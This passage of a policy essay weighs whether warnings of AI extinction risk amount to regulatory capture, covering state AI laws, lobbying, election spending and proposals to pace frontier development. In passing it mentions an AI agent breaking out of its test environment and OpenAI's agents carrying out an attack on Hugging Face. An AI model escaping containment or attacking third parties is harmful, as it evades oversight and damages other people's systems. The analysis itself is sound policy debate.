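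Mandatory disclosure and independent testing are the most promising common ground. An outside auditor with access to a model can check both whether it rates equally qualified applicants differently and whether it deceives its operators. Whistleblower protections would cover an employee who reports a biased product as well as one who reports a dangerous experiment. A government requirement to report serious incidents could cover both a wrongful arrest and an agent that broke out of its test environment.

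Other rules help with only one problem. Stronger security against model theft does not help a tenant whom software has wrongly rejected. A right to refuse automated decisions would help that tenant but would not restrain an AI agent in a company's data centre. Even a good disclosure rule will miss most hiring and housing software if it applies only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

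An alliance may also have political drawbacks. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes the investor Mike Solana, who objected in 2024 to using one term for both the survival of civilisation and the diversity of people in AI-generated pictures. Some people who fear extinction now make the distraction argument in reverse. They think the association with diversity has made the word "safety" suspect to Republicans who might otherwise have listened to warnings about loss of control.

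## Does concern about extinction serve the AI companies?

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, and critics have since asked what a company gains by frightening people about its own product. Their usual answer is regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this need not involve corruption. Politicians who know little about AI seek advice from experts, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that the dominant companies supplying it have their own interests at stake.

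### How fear could pay

Warnings may work as advertising, because investors and customers will suppose that a model that might threaten civilisation can also write good software. Companies that warn for this reason would likely warn most loudly when they have something to sell, and stop when the warnings start to cost them money.

Safety rules may also hurt small developers more than large ones. Suppose a rule costs every developer $10 million a year. A company with $50 million in revenue would spend 20 percent of it on compliance, while one with $5 billion would spend 0.2 percent. Exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue would give the small company the advantage, since it would pay nothing and larger companies would pay up to 2 percent. If fear of extinction serves large companies by burdening their small rivals, we would expect them to support costly rules and oppose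 exemptions for small developers.

Finally, concern about distant dangers may shift regulation away from current products. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks such as addiction and the loss of skills, compares the choice of which risks to prioritize to regulatory capture, because the industry is one of the groups trying to influence that choice. A company using distant dangers this way would likely welcome rules on future models while fighting rules on the ones it already sells.

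### Licences for advanced AI

In 2023 Sam Altman urged Congress to license companies that develop advanced AI. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, called for licences in a policy paper that May, and its president, Brad Smith, repeated the call to the Senate in September. Deborah Raji told Politico that a licensing regime would entrench existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would burden companies with vast resources and spare start-ups, because start-ups build less dangerous systems.

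Levine is right about start-ups that stay small, but a start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI must eventually build a frontier model, and would then need a permit that OpenAI already had. So a licence would protect the leading companies from their most serious challengers even if it exempted everyone else.

Not all of the leading companies wanted this protection. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic, then two years old, might have expected to be among the winners.

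### What the companies did about state laws

California's SB 1047 tested whether companies that had called for regulation would accept a binding rule. The 2024 bill required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and to be able to shut down the models they controlled. It did not require a licence, but OpenAI still opposed it, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, although he was building frontier models at xAI.

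Anthropic at first offered to support the bill only if legislators changed it. It wanted them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and rely less on penalties imposed before any harm had occurred. Legislators did much of what it asked, and also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

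The changes Anthropic sought reduced the bill's burden on every company it covered, including Anthropic. This could still be capture, since a company helped weaken the rules that would govern it. But the argument about small rivals predicts the opposite, because a company that wanted to burden its competitors would have kept the agency and the early penalties.

The table shows which developers would bear the main duties under SB 1047 and two later state laws.

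| Law | Who bears the main duties | Companies' positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously in favour after amendments |
| SB 53, California, signed in 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations that earn more than $500 million a year | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count instead |
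| RAISE Act, New York, as amended in 2026 | Much the same as SB 53 | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour, though both wanted a federal law |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's requirements, so the law is very unlikely to drive anyone out of business. Companies may also support it because a mild law could satisfy politicians who would otherwise pass a strict one.

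Companies that publish model weights have stronger grounds for complaint than small companies do. They cannot recall a model that others have downloaded, so liability for its misuse is a greater risk to them than to companies that sell access. In 2024, however, the leading American developer of open-weight models was Meta, which was far larger than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic

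In October 2025, about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Jack Clark published an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*), and he described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*).

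David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder. He said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas but held a slightly different view in some.

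Clark's reply did not address the charge, because a company can agree with a government on most subjects and still seek rules that hurt its rivals. A better answer is that Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, which puts its main duties on companies earning more than $500 million a year, as few start-ups do. Sacks had a stronger point about the number of state laws, because a small company may need a lawyer to find out which ones apply to it. But he was a venture capitalist, so he too had an interest in start-ups' costs.

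### Lobbying and election money

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*). Their combined $5.79 million was slightly less than the $5.9 million that Meta alone spent (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, so the companies that warn about AI were not the biggest spenders on lobbying.

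The records also cast doubt on the idea that concern about extinction had distracted politicians from current products. Anthropic lobbied on child safety online and on who pays for the electricity that data centres use, while OpenAI lobbied on subjects including copyright, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Companies would have had little reason to discuss these subjects if Congress had been ignoring them. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that listing a subject does not show which side a company took, so the records do not show whether the companies were trying to weaken rules on these subjects.

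Election spending shows the sides more clearly. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs founded in August 2025, wants light federal regulation. Its biggest donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to HR NEWS' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Public First, which Amodei helped fund, supports candidates who want stricter rules. A central dispute between such groups is whether Congress should override state AI laws, as UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* explains.

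The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote New York's RAISE Act and who ran for Congress in 2026 and lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. OpenAI had supported the RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, was funding the campaign against Bores. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

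Over the whole election, Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The campaign for regulation was therefore well funded, though its opponents' donors also gave heavily elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million in total, mainly to Republicans. Opponents of regulation can also succeed with less influence, because they only need to stop a bill in one chamber or persuade the president to veto it.

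This spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of extinction serves the industry as a whole. If it did, investors with billions of dollars in AI would have paid to spread that fear, not to defeat the politicians who acted on it. The spending does not rule out the narrower charge that the fear serves Anthropic. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First's network, and Anthropic gave millions to a linked nonprofit on condition that it not use the money in elections, according to Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026). The condition only partly limits the gift's effect on elections, because a gift for one purpose can free other money for campaigns.

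### Do warnings sell models?

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company initially gave it only to selected organisations. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, thought the limited release was somewhere between the greatest marketing hype ever and appropriate caution. People in the industry had told him that the model was useful but "not magical". Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, went further, calling existential risk Anthropic's marketing department.

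Anthropic also lost customers because of its caution. Masnick describes how the company began keeping data from its newest models for 30 days to investigate misuse, which drove away some large businesses. Its safeguards also moved people with ordinary questions to a weaker model. In June, Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, told the government about a way around those safeguards, which led to the export controls that took two models offline. A company that only wanted to sound dangerous could have avoided losing those businesses and giving ordinary users a weaker model.

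The timing of Amodei's warnings is suspicious because he called for a slowdown in September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. He added in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. But the attack on Hugging Face had happened that July, so someone who was sincerely worried would probably have spoken up at about the same time.

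### The calls to pace development

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the speed of automated AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The obstacle, according to the same article, is that a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to the others, even if they would all prefer to slow down together.

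Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but made no promise. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

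An agreement between competitors to slow AI development resembles a cartel, whose members agree to produce less than each would alone. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent such a deal. Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for some conversations about safety, and OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection when companies share information. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

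The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the fullest case against pacing, arguing that it would let the leading companies cut their enormous spending on training without fear that a rival would overtake them. It compares pacing to a plan that General Electric president Gerard Swope promoted during the Great Depression, under which trade associations would have kept prices high. The need to save money fits OpenAI and xAI better than Anthropic. The first two were losing money, while Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row, according to Karpf.

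Amodei partly concedes the point about competition. He wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He meant this as a reason for companies to take part, but a member of a cartel would also want to coordinate without losing commercial advantage.

Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on what the rule limits. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on some scale of ability, a rival's scores 80, and both improve by 20 points a year, so the rival is one year behind. If a rule limits everyone to 5 points a year, the gap stays at 20 points, but the rival now needs four years to reach the leader's present level. If the same limit applies only to models that score above 100, the rival keeps improving at full speed and reaches 100 after one year. The leader is then at 105, and the gap stays at 5 points while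 both companies improve at the limited pace. The AI Futures Project's definition of pacing is closer to the second rule, since it applies only above a specified level of ability. Amodei's proposed limits on the rate of progress could mean either.

Pacing could also favour companies with closed models over those with open ones. The American Conservative suggests that open models are the real target. It says that Hugging Face had to use the open model GLM to analyse the July attack because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked its questions. A rule that made open models scarce would therefore harm security as well as commerce. Amodei's plan did not mention open models, so the suspicion is about what regulators might do with it.

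### What the companies gave up

Amodei announced further steps in November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

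A six-week delay is a substantial sacrifice if Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, since it would use up almost half of a three-month lead. But outsiders cannot easily check whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start, and Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. OpenAI also paused training after the attack on Hugging Face, but its own agents had carried out the attack, so the pause is weaker evidence of voluntary restraint.

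Letting in outside evaluators is less of a burden for a company than delaying a model, and the benefit depends on what happens when the evaluators find a problem. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. The payment would give Accenture a financial reason not to offend Anthropic.

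In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also asked for legislation requiring testing, auditing and outside evaluators. He said a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's earlier draft bill would have overridden some state laws, so this is either a change of position or a sign that the exceptions matter a great deal.

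### The capture test, proposal by proposal

Economists use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a rule on principle and people who profit from it. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited from having no legal competition that day. The bootleggers profited even though the Baptists were sincere. Similarly, Anthropic's six-week delay is evidence that Amodei believes his warnings, but it doesn't show that his proposals are fair to competitors. A warning can also be true even if the company issuing it benefits from it.

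The 2023 licensing plan was the proposal most open to regulatory capture, because it would have let the government decide who could compete at the frontier. OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licensing, but Anthropic's Clark opposed it and Congress never enacted it. SB 1047 does not support the charge that concern about extinction serves the AI companies. Most of the large companies it would have bound opposed it, and Anthropic's changes weakened it.

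SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly pass the test because they put the main burden on companies large enough to bear it. The companies probably did get milder laws than legislators would have written without their involvement, but this came from resistance to regulation rather than fear of extinction. The campaign to override state laws would also benefit AI companies, and its main backers, such as Andreessen and Horowitz, oppose stricter safety rules.

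Compulsory outside evaluation could protect the public if the government chose the evaluators, paid them from a levy on the companies and could act on their findings. Under the present voluntary arrangements, companies choose their own evaluators, which leaves the public with little protection against lenient ones.

Coordinated pacing is the hardest proposal to defend against the charge that it serves the AI companies. It would require companies to cooperate in a way that antitrust law normally discourages, and a uniform limit on progress would prolong the leaders' advantage. A government could reduce the risk of favoring those companies by setting the limit itself, applying it only above a fixed level of ability, and forbidding any discussion of prices or customers. Until someone writes those terms down, critics have good reason to suspect that pacing would protect incumbents, even if Amodei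 is right that the industry is moving too fast.
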